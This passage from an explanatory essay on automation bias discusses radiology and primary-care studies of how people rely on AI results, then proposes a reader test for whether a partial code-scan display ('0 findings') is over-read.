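One experiment did test how to present a result that misses a problem. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, usually months apart. In three sessions, the X-rays carried the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from an AI. The researchers had deliberately labelled four X-rays with lung cancer as normal.

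Without AI, radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in 2.7% of readings of those four cases. With the false "Normal" labels, they failed in 33.0%. When the researchers said they would delete the AI's results afterwards instead of keeping them on record, the rate fell to 26.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the last version, the supposed AI also drew a box around the suspicious area on each X-ray it called abnormal, and the rate was 20.7%.

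The boxes never appeared on the four missed cancers, so they gave no direct help there. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other X-rays, leaving more attention for those marked normal. A software team could similarly try making warnings quicker to review, so that developers have more time for code without warnings.

The evidence for this is slight, however. The analysis covers five radiologists, so each percentage is based on 20 readings, and the boxes prevented roughly two or three misses. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same images three times. The experiment shows more clearly how much harm a false all-clear can do, since misses remained several times as frequent in every version as without AI.

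A display could also give the chance that a clean result is wrong, which medical researchers call the false omission rate. For the illustrative analyzer and a prior of 20%, it is 16.5%, or about one in six. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had also missed. Half sided with the patient suing the radiologist, but only a third did when told the AI's false omission rate. The jurors were assigning blame rather than looking for bleeds, and knowing the rate made them more lenient, so this result doesn't show whether it would make a developer search harder.

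### What it costs to discourage reliance

Teaching people to ignore a useful tool is only worthwhile if the tool is quite unreliable. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 simulated consultations. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with AI suggestions and 62.3% without, a difference of about one in every eight consultations.

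The doctors may also have relied too much on the AI. When its suggestion was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't, though this difference was not statistically conclusive. A warning strong enough to make doctors disregard the assistant would prevent some of these errors but would also lose the larger overall gain. The study used difficult cases and allowed no other reference sources, and the assistant's maker took part in it, so the benefit may be smaller in a real clinic.

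Checks also take time. In the bean task, Bo and colleagues' implied answers nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice, relative to the time they took to answer alone. If a team runs 50 scans a day, a five-minute forced check on each would take more than four hours of work a day. It makes more sense to save such checks for results where a miss would be expensive and the scan is known to be weak or incomplete, as with the web shop's payment code.

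### Testing a display on its readers

The experiments disagree too much for a designer to safely copy a measure from one of them. It is cheaper and more reliable to show the display to some intended readers and ask them what the result rules out. The designer knows what the check covers and can mark each answer right or wrong. Five statements would be enough for the web shop's scan.

| Statement | Did the scan establish it? |
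|---|---|
| The analyzer examined the login code | Yes |
| The analyzer's rules matched nothing in the login code | Yes |
| The analyzer examined the payment code | No, it could not parse it |
| The login code has no security flaws | No, the rules may have missed some |
| Customers cannot open each other's invoices | No, no rule covers this |

For each statement, readers answer "yes, the scan shows this", "no" or "I can't tell". The over-reading score is the share of "yes" answers to the last three statements, and the under-reading score is the share of "no" and "I can't tell" answers to the first two. Readers of a display covered in caveats could have a low over-reading score because they doubt everything, but their under-reading score would then be high.

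The designer should randomly show some readers the old "0 findings" line and others the new version. If half the readers of the old line wrongly think the analyzer examined the payment code, about 40 people per version would usually be enough to detect a drop to 20% with the new one.

Repeating the test with a scan that parsed all 400 files is also useful. With a good display, most readers answer "no" to the payment code statement after the partial scan and "yes" after the full one. If readers give the same answers for both, they are responding to the general tone of the display and not to the scan.

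A developer may answer correctly that the scan skipped the payment code and still approve the release when short of time. The designer can therefore add a practical task, such as asking readers to divide two days of review time among parts of the shop. Readers who understand that the scan was partial should give some of that time to payments and invoices. The test should include managers as well as developers, since the manager makes the release decision. It should leave out the people who designed the display, because they already know what it means.

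The designer should repeat the test after a month of daily use, with a new partial scan and different skipped files. If over-reading has risen again, the warning has lost its effect, and the team may need to show it less often.
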